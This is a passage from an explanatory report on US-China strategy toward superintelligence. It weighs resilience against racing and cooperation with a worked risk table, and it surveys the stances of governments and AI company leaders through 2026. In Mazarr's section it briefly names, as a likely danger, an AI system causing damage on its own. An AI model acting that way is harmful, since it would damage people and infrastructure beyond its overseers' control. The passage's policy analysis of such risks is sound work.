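Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They model it on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable after both had forces that could survive an attack. The strategy's priorities are to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

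Michael Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has more to do with relations between the two governments. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and show restraint in using new capabilities.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and improves its ability to detect accidents and trace attacks.
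- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society as a whole becomes harder to disrupt, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, dispersed data centres and plans for recovery.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. If this is right, neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. The more likely dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen or an AI system causing damage on its own. Attacking a rival's data centres would do little to prevent these.

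If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, the protected data centres and better intelligence in his strategy would still be useful in a sudden crisis. The promise not to attack would be much weaker, because a government that suddenly believed it was about to lose everything would have little reason to keep it. Mazarr says that promises alone would not be enough.

Preparation doesn't settle the choice between racing and cooperating, and it can change the answer. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of war and that the rival has a 35% chance of cheating on an agreement. With the other figures from the example above, the risks are:

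| Preparation | Risk from racing | Risk from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 31% |
| Protected data centres halve the chance of war from racing | 27% | 31% |
| The country can also resist a rival that cheats, which lowers the risk after cheating from 80% to 60% | 27% | 24% |

Protecting the data centres makes the state safer, but it also makes racing the better choice. Wider preparation, such as stronger cyber defences and nuclear forces that can survive an attack, makes trusting the rival less dangerous, which favours cooperation again. A government that wants to keep an agreement possible should therefore invest in both.

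Resilience can also make verification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, while Katzke and Futerman rely on data centres being large and visible so that states can check that nobody is cheating. A state could avoid most of this problem by strengthening and duplicating sites whose locations its rival already knows.

Preparation may also make economic sense. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses scenarios to explore how even small advantages in resilience could grow into decisive ones. Suppose one economy grows by 6% a year but permanently loses 3% of its output each year to AI accidents, while another grows by 5% and loses 1%. If they start at the same size, the second will be about 24% larger after 20 years. The result depends on how much output AI accidents destroy, but it gives even a government that cares only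 about winning a reason to prepare.

### Where governments and laboratories stand

American leaders often describe AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American policy has been less consistent, since the government has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

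Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support for the idea in China's public statements, known investments or how it concentrates its resources. He concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost the whole story. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to beat a foreign rival. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

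This is decent evidence about China's public policy but weaker about its intentions, because a government that planned to race might not announce it. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what China says and does in public, and they cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. In the example, American policy therefore affects *q* as well as *w*.

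The heads of AI companies have taken different positions on how fast to develop AI. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development and for global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the need to pace development, the news agency ANI reported. In an essay that August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord under which the companies will police themselves. The accord is voluntary and doesn't bind China.

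Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. The channel could lower *w* by helping each side recognise when an incident is an accident. It would do less to lower *q*, because neither government would learn what the other was training unless the talks also led to inspections of data centres.
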